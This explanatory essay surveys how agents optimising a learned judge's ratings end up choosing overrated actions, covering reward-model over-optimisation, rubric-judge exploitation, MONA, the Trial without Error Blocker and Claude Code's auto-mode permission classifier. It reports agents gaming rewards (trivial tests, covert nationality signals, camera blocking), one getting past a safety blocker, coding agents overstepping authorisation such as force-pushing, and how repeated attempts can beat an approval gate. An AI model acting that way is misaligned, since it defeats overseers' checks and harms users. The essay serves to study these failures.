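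They also looked for heavy tails in two reward models, the larger of which, Starling 7B-alpha, had about 7 billion parameters. Scores for 16,000 texts written by a chatbot roughly followed a bell curve. Scores for 30,000 strings of random tokens were harder to interpret for Starling, but consistent with light tails. These results are moderately reassuring, but the tests measured the distribution of scores rather than of errors, because nobody knew the errors.

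Bounded scores, which Kwa and colleagues mention as a way to prevent the catastrophe, limit the size of each error but don't stop an agent from favouring over-rated actions. A rating between 0 and 1 can't have a heavy-tailed error in the strict sense, because the error can never exceed 1. But if good actions score 0.9 and one harmful action in a thousand scores 1.0, an agent that examines thousands of actions will usually choose a harmful one.

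### Learning from a fixed record

Much the same problem occurs in offline reinforcement learning, where a program learns from a fixed record of past actions and can't try new ones. The program fits a value function, usually written $Q(s,a)$, which predicts the total future reward from taking action $a$ in situation $s$. It then looks for the actions with the highest predicted values. The record contains no outcomes for most of those actions, much as an overseer has rated only a few of the actions an agent might take.

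In *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (2018), Scott Fujimoto and colleagues called the resulting mistakes extrapolation error. They attributed them to algorithms that choose actions by learned value without considering how accurate that value is. To address this, they restricted the program to actions similar to those in the record. A follow-up, *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019), found that existing methods played Atari video games worse than the program whose play they had learned from. The methods that did best also had stable value estimates.

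Offline reinforcement learning is harder than predicting approval in one respect. Many of its algorithms train their value estimate for the current situation on their own highest prediction for the next one, so an overestimate at one step can spread to earlier steps. A predictor trained directly on an overseer's ratings avoids this feedback.

A more recent experiment also avoids this, which makes it a closer parallel. *Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2025) describes value functions trained only on recorded actions. Each action is a set of numbers, such as the forces on a robot's joints. The researchers searched for the action with the highest predicted value in each situation and measured its size, where 1 is the largest the robot can perform.

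| Simulated task | Average size of recorded actions | Average size of highest-valued actions |
|---|---|---|
| Hopping on one leg | 0.62 | 0.95 |
| Turning a pen in a robot hand | 0.84 | 0.99 |
| Crossing a small maze | 0.81 | 0.99 |
| Crossing a very large maze | 0.81 | 0.98 |

The search went almost to the edge of the allowed range every time. The researchers attribute this to straight-line extrapolation. If predicted value is rising at the edge of the data, the search follows the trend until it reaches a physical limit. When an action is made of many numbers, an upward trend in any one of them can be enough to take the search to its limit. Layer norm, which keeps predictions within a bound, made almost no difference to where the search ended.

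These figures show where the search goes, but not how bad the actions there are. In some tasks the most forceful action may be the best one. The evidence of harm is indirect. When the researchers trained value functions to slope downwards outside the data, the programs matched or beat earlier methods on a range of tasks.

### Bland scores and rare exceptions

Large networks, including most reward models, are more likely to revert to a constant output for unfamiliar inputs than to continue a trend. If every novel action received the same middling score, a search could not use the scores to choose among them.

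But a novel action can get the highest rating even without a search, if the predictor gives the same high score to everything it doesn't recognise. Suppose that score is 0.97. In an easy situation, a familiar action might score 0.99 and beat every novel one. In a hard situation, where the familiar actions are all correctly rated 0.3, any novel action beats them. The agent would try something unfamiliar precisely when its familiar options are poor. If the constant were 0.2, it would stick to familiar actions in both situations.

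Reversion is also only a tendency, with exceptions such as the altered digits and the speckled faces. Suppose that 99% of novel actions score 0.5, and 1% have a feature that raises their score to 0.95. The average score for a novel action is about 0.50, and a developer who tested a few dozen at random could easily conclude that the predictor was cautious. An agent that considers 10 novel actions has about a 10% chance of finding at least one exception. With 100 actions the chance is 63%, and with 1,000 it is nearly certain. If the best familiar action scores 0.9, the agent chooses an exception whenever it finds one.

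The number of exceptions an agent meets depends on where its candidate actions come from. Kwa and colleagues ran a program that repeatedly altered a string of tokens to raise its Starling score. After 1,000 rounds, the best string scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for text written by the Llama 2 chatbot. Llama 2 would produce that string with a probability of about $e^{-1340}$, so no realistic amount of sampling would find it. A reward model can therefore be fairly safe for choosing among answers that a chatbot proposes, but much less safe as the target of a search over all possible text. A powerful reinforcement-learning run is somewhere in between, since it starts from the chatbot's usual answers and moves towards whatever scores well.

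### A gate that an agent can try again

Instead of ranking actions, many systems carry out an action the agent proposes if its predicted rating is above a threshold. This doesn't remove the bias. Marks (2013), in *The Satisficer's Curse*, argues that systematic overvaluation arises whenever somebody accepts an uncertain option because its estimate exceeds a positive threshold, even if there are no rival options.

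A gate that accepts any action scoring above a threshold also favours novel actions, because accurate scores rarely put a worthless action over the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 1 and all the actions are truly worth 0. If the errors have a standard deviation of 1.0, as for the novel actions above, 16% get through, with an average overestimate of 1.53, almost the same as for the best of ten. If the standard deviation is 0.2, as for the familiar actions, fewer than one in three million get through.

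When an agent picks the highest-rated action, considering more actions makes the chosen action's overestimate larger. When a gate approves or rejects each action separately, the average overestimate among approved actions stays the same however many the agent proposes, but each new proposal is another chance for a bad action to pass. If a gate wrongly approves 5% of harmful proposals, and its errors are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is 40% after ten harmful proposals and 92% after fifty.

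Real attempts are rarely independent. A deterministic gate gives the same proposal the same score every time, and slight variations probably receive similar scores, so fifty rewordings may be equivalent to only a few independent attempts. But an agent that can see why the gate refused a proposal, or how close it came to passing, can use that feedback to improve its next attempt. With enough feedback and no limit on attempts, it is searching for a high score much as a maximising agent would. A gate's main advantage is that it can refuse every proposal, whereas an agent that must take the highest-scoring action always acts, unless abstaining is an option.

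### Would a true expected value be immune?

The rule that Christiano gave Arthur is to maximise the expected rating given everything Arthur knows. An agent that really did this would not suffer the optimizer's curse. Let $D$ be all of the agent's evidence, and suppose each score is a posterior mean, the correct average of the possible ratings in light of that evidence: $\hat r_i = \mathbb{E}[r^*_i \mid D]$. The evidence determines which action $k$ has the highest score, so learning that $k$ won tells the agent nothing new. Therefore

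$$\mathbb{E}[r^*_k \mid D] = \hat r_k ,$$

and the chosen action is on average exactly as good as its score.

This doesn't contradict the earlier proof, because that proof assumed scores whose errors average zero for any given true rating. A posterior mean corrects for the fact that an extreme score is probably partly luck. Smith and Winkler recommend this correction, which for normal distributions is

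$$\hat r_{\text{corrected}} = \alpha\,\hat r + (1-\alpha)\,\mu, \qquad \alpha = \frac{1}{1+(\sigma_{\text{error}}/\sigma_{\text{true}})^2},$$

where $\mu$ is the average true rating of such actions, $\sigma_{\text{true}}$ is how widely their true ratings vary, and $\sigma_{\text{error}}$ is the typical size of the error. Suppose true ratings average 0 with a standard deviation of 0.5. A familiar action with an error of 0.2 keeps 86% of its score, so 0.5 becomes 0.43. A novel action with an error of 1.0 keeps 20%, so 1.5 becomes 0.3, and the familiar action wins. In titotal's simulation, the same correction switched the evaluator's choice to a well-evidenced charity 90% of the time, and the final choice between the two kinds was right about 75% of the time.

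A learned score is not a posterior mean in this sense. Training with squared error pushes predictions towards the average rating for each input, but only for inputs like the training data. Nothing forces the network to lower a novel action's high score to account for how little evidence supports it. From the score alone, the agent also can't distinguish a predicted 0.9 based on a thousand similar cases from one based on none.

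Reversion to a constant resembles the correction because it pulls uncertain scores towards an average, but it uses the training average, which may be too high for novel actions. Reversion also fails for some actions, and a maximising agent is most likely to choose those.

Developers could try to add the correction themselves, but they would need to know how large the errors on novel actions are and how much the true ratings vary. Ben-Haim asks where the probabilities describing these quantities are supposed to come from, and titotal points out that an evaluator observes only estimates that mix the true values with error. An overseer who rated a sample of novel actions would supply some of this information, but a correction fitted to randomly sampled actions could still be too weak for the actions that an extensive search finds.

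### Must an agent search against its own evaluator?

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, thinks the problem comes from giving an agent the wrong kind of goal. In *Don't align agents to evaluations of plans* (2022), he imagines a mother who can choose what her child cares about. One version of the child wants to do whatever his mother would evaluate as working hard, and the other wants to work hard. The first has a reason to look for behaviour that his model of his mother would over-rate. The second doesn't, because finding such behaviour wouldn't get any work done.

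Turner accepts that the second child also judges plans and can misjudge them. Someone suggested to him that such a child, after reading some popular neuroscience, might ask a friend to operate on his brain to make him more hardworking. Turner agreed that this was possible and called it an upward error in evaluation. But he claims that the child isn't looking for such errors and would want to avoid them.

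By this argument, an approval-directed agent is like the first child. Turner thinks the danger should be fairly mild if the agent chooses from a small set of actions. But if an action can be as rich as three paragraphs of English, he expects a smart agent to find and exploit actions that seriously mislead the evaluator. He is about 95% confident that nobody will train an evaluator that is secure against an agent as intelligent as itself.

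Readers had already challenged the argument in comments on Turner's earlier essay, *Don't design agents which exploit adversarial inputs*. One replied that planning, meaning the search for plans that score well, may be too useful to give up, in which case researchers will have to make it safe. Turner answered that he did not object to planning. He said he usually considers at most three plans himself, and most of the work goes into thinking of good ones.

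Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, asked whether this was still maximisation over a smaller set. He argued that people consider few plans and generally don't try to fool themselves, but still join cults and invent destructive ideologies. An AI system as capable as a whole society might have to search as much as that society does, and so might come across as many dangerous ideas. Turner replied that con artists and other people competing for followers cause most of these failures. Dai thought that many of them began with people sincerely trying to answer hard questions.

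The arithmetic of the curse supports Dai in one respect, because the overestimate comes from comparing uncertain scores, whatever the agent wants. With three equally good plans, the overestimate is already 0.85 standard deviations, more than half the figure for ten. Similarly, the robot arm learned to spin without any intent to fool its reward model, because training reinforced whatever scored well.

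But Turner is right that the way an agent generates its options matters a great deal. An agent that deliberately searches for high scores may quickly find a one-in-a-million exception that it would rarely come across by considering three sensible plans. Another commenter suggested that a reflective agent would realise, before searching through every possible plan, that the search was likely to return one that fools its evaluator, and would search some other way.

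An approval-directed agent could reason like this if choosing a search method were one of the actions it scored. An overseer who understood the optimizer's curse would rate a search low if it was known to return overrated actions. The predictor would have to predict that rating correctly, which may be easier than judging every strange action the search might find. This approach would fail if the predictor overrated the search method too, and the definition of an approval-directed agent doesn't rule that out.

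Dai also worried that an AI system that doesn't maximise might be outcompeted by one that does. Turner thinks this is backwards, because a system that searches everything has to spend effort defending its evaluator against its own search. A third commenter argued that maximising over uncertain estimates mostly selects noise, and that practical systems do better with softmax, a rule that chooses randomly but favours higher scores. Dai replied that softmax makes almost the same choice as maximising when one option scores far above the rest. Softmax would therefore reduce the effect of small errors but give little protection from a harmful action with a hugely inflated score.

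## What have experiments with learned judges found?

To measure how much a predictor overrates an agent's choices, researchers must compare its ratings with the overseer's. Careful human verdicts are expensive, so most experiments replace the overseer with a substitute that can rate any action cheaply, such as a video game's score or a larger AI model. Researchers train a predictor on a sample of the substitute's ratings, train an agent to maximize the predictor's ratings, and then compare the predictor's and substitute's ratings of the agent's choices. The substitute's ratings are correct by definition, so any difference is the predictor's error.

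### Ratings that stop early

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained programs to play Atari games and control simulated robots without showing them the score. Contractors, or a program that knew the true score, compared pairs of clips one or two seconds long. A reward predictor learned from these comparisons while the programs in training learned to maximise the predicted reward. The comparisons covered less than 1% of those programs' experience.

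Normally the comparisons continued throughout training, so the predictor kept learning about the program's latest behaviour. When the researchers stopped collecting them early, the program sometimes learned to avoid losing points in Pong but not to score any, which led to extremely long rallies. The early clips probably showed the program losing most points, so they contained few examples of it winning one. The predictor seems to have mistakenly rated endless rallying about as highly as winning, though the mistake only wasted time.

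More varied examples can prevent some of these failures. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) added recordings of expert play, because a program that explores at random produces clips too similar for comparing them to provide much information. In Montezuma's Revenge, which requires a lot of exploration, the program made no progress with comparisons alone. In Private Eye, a program trained on both the recordings and comparisons did much worse than one that only imitated the expert, unless the researchers also used the expert's clips as examples of preferred play. A low game score doesn't show whether the predictor overrated bad moves or underrated good ones.

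### How the true score rises and falls

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effect in language models. A reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model, served as the overseer and labelled 100,000 pairs of answers to a broad range of instructions. The researchers used 90,000 of those labels to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a GPT-3 language model against each small reward model and scored the resulting answers with the gold model.

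At first both scores rose. Later the small reward model's score kept rising while the gold score fell, a pattern that researchers call over-optimisation. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised language model and the original, which measures how far its behaviour has moved. For best-of-N and reinforcement learning, the change in the gold score closely followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

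A larger $\alpha$ means a bigger initial gain, and a larger $\beta$ means an earlier and steeper decline. Both depend on the method, the size of the reward model and the amount of training data. According to the formulas, the best-of-N score peaks at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$, and the gain is gone at twice that distance. With reinforcement learning, the score peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$, and the gain is gone at about 2.7 times that distance. Beyond that point, the gold model would score the original language model's answers higher than the optimized ones.

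Best-of-N rarely gets that far because its KL divergence is only $\log N - (N-1)/N$, or 5.9 for 1,000 candidates. If the gold score peaked there, losing the whole gain would take four times the divergence, or about 50 billion candidates. Reinforcement learning has no such limit, because each training step starts from the behaviour the previous step produced. With no penalty for diverging from the original model, $d$ grew roughly in proportion to the number of steps.

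The researchers chose the best-of-N formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 candidates, and it then successfully predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$, so optimisation against them did less damage. Reward models of every size were barely better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Optimising a larger language model did not make the problem worse, although the researchers compared only two sizes.

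Independent, normally distributed errors can't explain the fall in the gold score, because answers with higher scores would still be better on average. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the fall mostly to answers unlike the reward model's training data. For example, a reward model that has learned to reward length may keep doing so even when answers are so long that extra length no longer helps. Errors with an unusual distribution could also cause the fall, and the experiment didn't distinguish between these explanations.

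The damaging errors were the small model's overestimates of the answers that optimisation selected. If a developer used the small model's score to decide which answers were acceptable, these errors would become false approvals. In the experiment they led to poorer answers to routine instructions, and the gold score doesn't measure whether any were harmful. Real overseers might also disagree with a reward model where another reward model would agree, since the two models may share blind spots. The researchers warn that their formulas may fail for language models capable enough to manipulate a reward model deliberately.

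*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that methods that train a language model directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model, over-optimise too. The study used GPT-4's preferences in place of the overseer's, and the reinforcement-learning formula fitted the results well. The smaller language models relied more on simple features such as length. A theoretical paper, *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), examines how far a developer should optimise, given the number of comparisons it has collected.

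### Making old ratings count for new answers

Fresh ratings should reduce over-optimisation because they cover the answers that the language model has started to give. Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit for a run divided into $k$ rounds, each with a new reward model. If each round covers a distance $d/k$ and the same formula applies each time, the final gold score is

$$R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta\log d + \beta\log k).$$

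Four rounds would produce about 2.4 times the gain of a single round, measured at the distance where the single round would peak. This figure is a calculation, not an experimental result, and assumes that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same from round to round.

Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, tried to improve the reward model without new ratings. They treat over-optimisation as distribution shift, a mismatch between the data a model learned from and the data it is used on. People rate answers from the original language model, $\pi_1$, but training needs accurate scores for answers from the current one, $\pi_i$. Even unlimited ratings of the original model's answers might not fix this, because a reward model that can't reproduce human judgement everywhere will fit the answers it was trained on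 at the expense of others.

Their method retrains the reward model on the old comparisons, but gives more weight to those that the current language model is more likely to produce. For a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$, the weight is

$$w = \frac{\pi_i(y_w)}{\pi_1(y_w)} \times \frac{\pi_i(y_l)}{\pi_1(y_l)}.$$

If the current model is ten times as likely as the original to write the preferred answer and three times as likely to write the rejected one, the comparison counts 30 times as much. The researchers retrained the reward model only from time to time because retraining after every update would take too much computation.

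This method worked significantly better than standard training on a summarising task and a chatbot task. It adds no new human judgements, so its success is good evidence that distribution shift causes part of the problem. But it can only give more weight to answers that somebody has already rated. It would not help with the string of tokens that Kwa and colleagues found by search, which a chatbot would almost never produce in its ordinary answers. The method's theoretical guarantee also weakens as the largest weight grows, which tends to happen as the language model moves away from its starting point.

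### A lenient judge with a checklist

Many developers now score answers with a general-purpose language model and a rubric, which is a list of criteria written for each question. This judge needs no training on an overseer's ratings, but an agent can still learn to exploit it. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained language models with up to 8 billion parameters to answer medical and scientific questions. The training judge, GPT-4o mini, marked each criterion as met or unmet, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria marked as met.

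Every 20 training steps, the researchers tested the language model on questions from a different source. The answers were graded by GPT-4o mini, which was the training judge, and by Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model that cost 20 times as much. On medical questions, both scores rose at first. Sonnet's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o mini's kept rising to 72%. The decline in Sonnet's score was much steeper on scientific questions.

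| Stronger judge's score, largest language model | Peak | Average over steps 400–600 | Average over steps 400–600 with about half the criteria dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical questions | 31.2% | 28.2% | 30.1% |
| Scientific questions | 67.5% | 50.4% | 57.4% |

The last column shows the remedy the researchers tested, which was to ignore a different random selection of criteria at each training step. A trick that satisfies a single criterion then earns nothing about half the time. Peak scores were similar with and without this change, so it mainly slowed the later decline.

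The stronger judge is not ground truth either, so Yang and colleagues don't interpret the size of the gap between the two scores, which was already 29 points before it widened to 44. A judge that was too strict or too lenient by a constant amount would not make the gap widen. The stronger judge may still have become less fair as the answers changed, but the late answers consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists, which suggests that they had got worse. On science, every late answer also reached the maximum length, so some may have lost marks because they were cut off.

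Nearly all of the training judge's errors were false approvals of individual criteria. At most 3.1% of the time, it marked a criterion as unmet when the stronger judge marked it as met. This doesn't show that the training judge rarely underrates answers in general, because training selected for answers that it scored highly. Good answers that it underrated would have become less common as training went on.

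The answers got worse mainly on criteria that required substance. When the researchers dropped half the criteria during training, medical answers met 44.0% of the context-awareness criteria, up from 31.3%, while communication hardly improved. Ignoring a patient's circumstances could be much more serious than poor organisation, but the study doesn't report how many answers would have been dangerous to follow.

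### Biases that cost less than they seem to

A reward model's errors can look serious in a controlled comparison but matter little when it chooses among a language model's ordinary answers. Fein and colleagues found that reward models favour answers that agree with the user, and that a reward model's accuracy could vary by 2% to 28% depending on where the correct answer appeared in a list. The models also scored text slightly higher or lower if it resembled the writing of particular language models. These biases could produce false approvals or false refusals, depending on which answers they favoured.

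Fein and colleagues removed some biases from reward models without retraining them. To correct for length, for example, they compared a model's internal signals for long and short versions of the same correct answers. They used the average difference as a direction representing length, and removed the part of each new answer's signals along that direction. They tested this on school mathematics problems, with each reward model choosing among 64 answers. The correction almost eliminated the relationship between length and score, but it raised accuracy only from 62.1% to 62.8%. Length bias therefore had little effect on accuracy in this task, even though it had looked serious in tests with deliberately padded answers.

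They could not remove the preference for agreeing with users in the same way. Corrections that reduced agreement with wrong suggestions also reduced agreement with correct ones or had other drawbacks. This may be because agreement is often a sign of a good answer. The experiments used questions with known answers, so they provide little evidence about open-ended advice, where flattery might do more damage.

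### Agents that don't plan for later rewards

An agent that takes several steps can use an early one to make a later one look better than it is. MONA, the training method that Farquhar and colleagues developed, removes the reward for doing this. Ordinary reinforcement learning favours an action if it leads to higher rewards later. MONA favours an action only for its immediate reward $r^I$ and the overseer's approval $r^A$, which includes the overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later:

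$$\text{choose the } a \text{ that maximises } r^I(s,a) + r^A(s,a).$$

Without the immediate reward, this is Arthur's rule. The agent can still carry out long plans, but only if the overseer can see at each step why the action is a good idea.

In one experiment, an agent based on the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. Another language model checked whether the tests were correct, but not whether they covered enough cases. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught the agent to write correct but trivial tests that poor code could pass. Agents trained with MONA on the same ratings earned less reward but wrote programs that did better on hidden tests, on average over ten runs of each method.

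In another experiment, an agent rewrote loan applications to remove the applicant's nationality, then decided whether to lend using only the rewritten text. The researchers had made nationality perfectly predict the right answer, so the agent could get more reward by cheating. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught it to signal nationality through its tone. For example, it described the same finances more negatively when the applicant was English than when she was Welsh. Agents trained with MONA did not do this. But the cheating returned when the researchers had an unchanging copy of the model read the rewritten application and make a lending decision, and based approval on that decision. Approval then depended on results, so the agent had a reason to influence the copy.

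The ratings in these experiments were deliberately incomplete, so the failures came mostly from what the overseer rewarded, not from errors in predicting the overseer. MONA also doesn't protect against a single overrated action. In the programming task, an agent could still write code that recognised the expected tests and printed the right outputs. If a predictor wrongly predicts that the overseer would approve of cancelling the home insurance, an agent trained with MONA will cancel it.

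In the third experiment, Camera Dropbox, an agent on a small grid was meant to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the game when it detected a box going in. The agent could block the camera by pushing something in front of it, then get a second box into the hole and score twice. The researchers calculated exact approval from a program that already behaved as intended, then added random noise to simulate an overseer with worse foresight. As the noise increased, the most short-sighted agents did the intended task less reliably. Even with a lot of noise, agents that planned a few steps ahead could do well without blocking the camera. Random noise is a fairly mild test, because a learned predictor may make the same mistake every time it evaluates a certain kind of action.

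### No hacking, and not much else

*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) replaced the exact approval with learned approval. One classifier predicted the probability that a move was part of intended play, and another predicted the probability that it was part of a hack. The approval was the first probability minus the second. Heath tried several versions, and the agent trained with the best one never hacked.

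| Source of the reward | Games with hacking | Games played as intended | Training steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% | About 1 million |
| MONA with exact approval | 0.0% | 99.9% | About 1 million |
| MONA with the best learned approval | 0.0% | 11.9% | 1,536 |

The first two rows come from results that Farquhar and colleagues released. Heath trained the agent in the last row for only 1,536 steps, or about 30 full-length games of 50 steps each. Most of Heath's results, including those for the versions that did worse, come from single runs, so another run might have turned out differently.

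The 0% in the last row is very weak evidence that the learned judge was safe. Hacking is harder than the intended task, because the agent has to block the camera and then get two boxes into the hole instead of one. An agent that usually can't deliver one box will hardly ever complete a hack, even if the judge gives hacks the highest possible score.

The useful figure is how often an agent hacks when it is skilled enough to do so. Suppose a researcher watches 100 games, and the agent shows enough skill in only 12. If it hacks in none of those 12, its true hacking rate in such games could still be as high as 22%, at the 95% confidence level.

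Heath points out that the agent had little opportunity to hack, and that longer training might lead to either competence or hacking. Training an agent by ordinary reinforcement learning for the same 1,536 steps would provide a fairer comparison. If that agent didn't hack either, the lack of hacking couldn't be credited to the learned judge. A researcher could also test the judge without training an agent, by checking whether the judge scores recorded hacks below intended play.

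It is also unclear why the agent mostly failed at its task. The judge may have given low scores to good moves (false refusals), or the agent may have needed more practice. Even if the agent had succeeded without hacking, the experiment would not have shown how the judge handled novel actions, because one of the judge's classifiers had learned specifically to recognise this hack.

### A blocker that worked for 16 million frames

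A learned judge can also appear safe for a long time before an agent finds its weakness. In *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017), a person watched a program learn to play Atari games and vetoed any action that would cause a catastrophe. After about four and a half hours, a neural network called the Blocker, trained to imitate those vetoes, took over from the person. The experiment is therefore a direct test of a learned judge that can block actions.

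For the experiment, the researchers defined a catastrophe as moving the paddle too close to the bottom of the screen in Pong, or as the program shooting its own barriers in Space Invaders. The Blocker prevented every catastrophe in both games, and the programs still learned to play well. In Pong, it even stopped a program that the researchers had trained to seek out the forbidden area.

Road Runner was harder. The catastrophe was losing a life on the first level, usually by touching the Coyote. Dying at the right moment lets a player repeat part of that level and collect more points, so the program could score higher by getting past the Blocker. An early version of the Blocker kept deaths very low for 16 million frames. Then the program learned to run along the top of the screen to the corner and wait there for the Coyote. The Blocker failed to classify this unusual position as dangerous,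 and deaths rose almost to the level of a program with no oversight. An experiment stopped after 10 million frames would have missed this failure.

The researchers suspected that the position fooled the network because it looked different from the others. But they fixed much of the problem by spending 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the training labels, which cut the average death rate from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame. Bad labels may have contributed as much as novelty. Without a Blocker the rate was 0.005, so the corrected version prevented about 98% of deaths but still allowed about 100 per million frames.

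These deaths, which occurred only in a game, resulted from false approvals. To keep false approvals rare, the researchers set the Blocker's threshold so that it vetoed even slightly suspicious actions, and accepted more false refusals in return. Those refusals did little harm because the program could usually make another safe move. A false refusal could do much more harm in a task with only one good way forward.

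Collecting enough catastrophes to train a Blocker can also be slow. The researchers estimated the time required as

$$\text{time per observation} \times \text{observations per catastrophe} \times \text{catastrophes needed}.$$

In Pong, a person spent 0.8 seconds on each observation and saw one catastrophe in every 166 observations, so collecting the 120 catastrophes needed took a little over four hours. Once the program had learned to avoid the forbidden area, it attempted a catastrophe about once in 100,000 observations. If it had been that safe from the start, collecting 120 catastrophes would have taken about 110 days. A competent agent therefore gives its overseer few examples of actions to reject, and a predictor needs such examples to recognise harm.

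### Actions of a kind that nobody rated

Delphi, a model of moral judgement that the Allen Institute for AI released in 2021, is a well-known example of false approval in text. It had learned from people's judgements of everyday situations, and it approved of some atrocities when users phrased them oddly. Almost anyone would have seen that these actions were wrong despite the wording. Users were looking for embarrassing answers, so the examples show that such errors can happen but not how common they are. Delphi only answered questions, so its mistakes did no direct harm.

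None of these studies withheld a whole type of action from the predictor and then tested it on that type. In the language-model experiments, the answers gradually became less familiar as training continued, and the researchers didn't separate new wording from new consequences or new circumstances. A better test for a household assistant would collect the owner's ratings of bookings, messages and purchases, leaving out anything to do with insurance. The owner would then rate a random sample of insurance actions, along with the insurance actions the assistant chose. Overestimates in the random sample would mean the predictor was optimistic about insurance actions in general. Any further overestimate among the chosen actions would come from selection.

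None of the studies graded errors by severity either. Saunders and colleagues separated catastrophes from ordinary mistakes but counted every catastrophe equally. The language-model studies reported average scores or accuracy, so many slightly worse answers could produce the same result as a few dangerous ones.

People acted as overseers in some of the Atari experiments, but they judged quickly. Contractors took three to five seconds to compare two clips, and the person watching Pong spent less than a second on each observation. That is probably enough time to see whether a paddle is in the wrong place. Christiano imagined Hugh spending a few hours on each action, and none of these experiments compared a predictor with judgements made that carefully.

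## How do approval classifiers for coding agents fail in use?

Coding agents are language models that write software and run commands on a developer's computer. Some commands delete data or change systems that other people depend on, so agents have usually asked the developer for permission first. Several companies now let a second model grant or deny permission instead, so predicted approval controls real actions as well as game moves and chatbot answers.

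The main example is auto mode in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. In August 2026, Anthropic announced that new sessions on several subscription plans would start in this mode (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). By November, interactive sessions on every plan started in it, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

Auto mode's classifier is a general-purpose language model that follows written rules, not a model trained only on an overseer's ratings. Anthropic didn't sort its test cases by novelty, so the classifier's error rates combine familiar and unfamiliar actions.

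Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) explains the design. Some low-risk kinds of action run without a check. For everything else, the classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's commands. Engineers removed the agent's explanations so that the agent couldn't argue the classifier into approving something. They also removed the results of the agent's commands, because an attacker might have planted instructions there.

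A fast first filter gives a yes-or-no answer and is instructed to err towards blocking. If it flags an action, the model reviews the same information and writes out its reasoning before deciding. The rules list more than twenty kinds of action to block, such as mass deletion of cloud storage, along with some exceptions. Under these rules, anything the agent chooses on its own is unauthorised until the user authorises it. After a block, the agent looks for a safer way to continue.

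### Nine misses in 52

Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 actions from its employees' ordinary work and on 52 real "overeager" actions, in which the agent was trying to help but went beyond what the user had authorised. The classifier blocked 0.4% of the ordinary actions (false refusals) and let through 17% of the overeager ones (false approvals).

The 17% figure is imprecise because it represents only nine of 52 actions. Its 95% confidence interval is about 9% to 30%, compared with about 0.3% to 0.5% for the 0.4% figure.

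These intervals account only for chance variation. The 52 actions came from sessions where an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it afterwards, so the set leaves out overeager actions that nobody noticed. Those might also be harder for a classifier to catch. Anthropic also used this test set to tune the first filter, so for both reasons the miss rate on new overeager actions could be higher than 17%.

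Even a low error rate produces many errors over many actions. If one action in 1,000 is overeager, then out of 100,000 actions the classifier would let through about 17 of the 100 overeager ones and block about 400 harmless ones.

The first filter alone missed only 6.6% of the overeager actions. The second stage, a reasoning step, can clear an action that the filter flagged, but it never reviews one that the filter passed. About six in ten misses were therefore actions that the filter flagged and the second stage cleared. The second stage also cut false refusals from 8.5% to 0.4%. Without it, the system would have blocked about 800 more of the 10,000 ordinary actions. Anthropic saw the same trade-off in 1,000 artificial attempts to send private data elsewhere, where the second stage raised the miss rate from 1.8% to 5.7%.

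### Consent to something similar

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the action as dangerous but wrongly judged that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user might tell the agent to "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or set of proposed changes to a program). The agent then tries to force-push, which overwrites the recorded history of the code and can destroy a colleague's work. The classifier treats the request as permission, even though the user never mentioned overwriting history. In other cases, the classifier treated the user's approval of a similar earlier action as permission for the new one.

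Force-pushing is a standard command that appears often in the training data of any model trained on programmers' writing, but its use in these circumstances is new. Similarly, if the owner of a household assistant says "sort out my subscriptions", a classifier could correctly predict everything that cancelling the home insurance would do and still treat the instruction as permission to cancel it.

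Anthropic tried rewriting the classifier's instructions, but every fix it found did more harm than good, probably because people rarely spell out every command they want. A classifier that required explicit permission would block much of the work they had asked for. An experimental version that read only the agent's commands, not the user's messages, missed the fewest overeager actions but blocked things that users had plainly requested.

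Some language models are good at judging permission when somebody has written it down. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents 50 scenarios, each with one fixed operation, such as a refund, and four sets of evidence about who had authorised it. The operation was permitted under two of the sets and forbidden under the other two, so a model could not succeed by always approving or always refusing refunds. Of eight systems tested on 160 of these cases, two made no mistakes. Three others approved between 6 and 17 of the 80 forbidden operations and refused between 8 and 15 of the 80 permitted ones. A filter built to detect harmful content approved 72 of the forbidden operations, presumably because operations such as refunds don't look harmful.

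### Limits that nobody stated

Users of coding agents often don't state their limits, and independent researchers have found much higher error rates in those cases. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, gave Claude Code 128 deliberately ambiguous tasks soon after auto mode appeared. Each request made the user's aim clear but didn't fully specify what the agent could touch or how much risk was acceptable. Auto mode let through 81.0% of the unauthorised actions (95% confidence interval 73.8% to 87.4%). More than a third of all actions that changed something never reached the classifier, because auto mode allows those kinds of action automatically. Of the actions it reviewed, the classifier missed 70.3% of the unauthorised ones and blocked 31.9% of the authorised ones.

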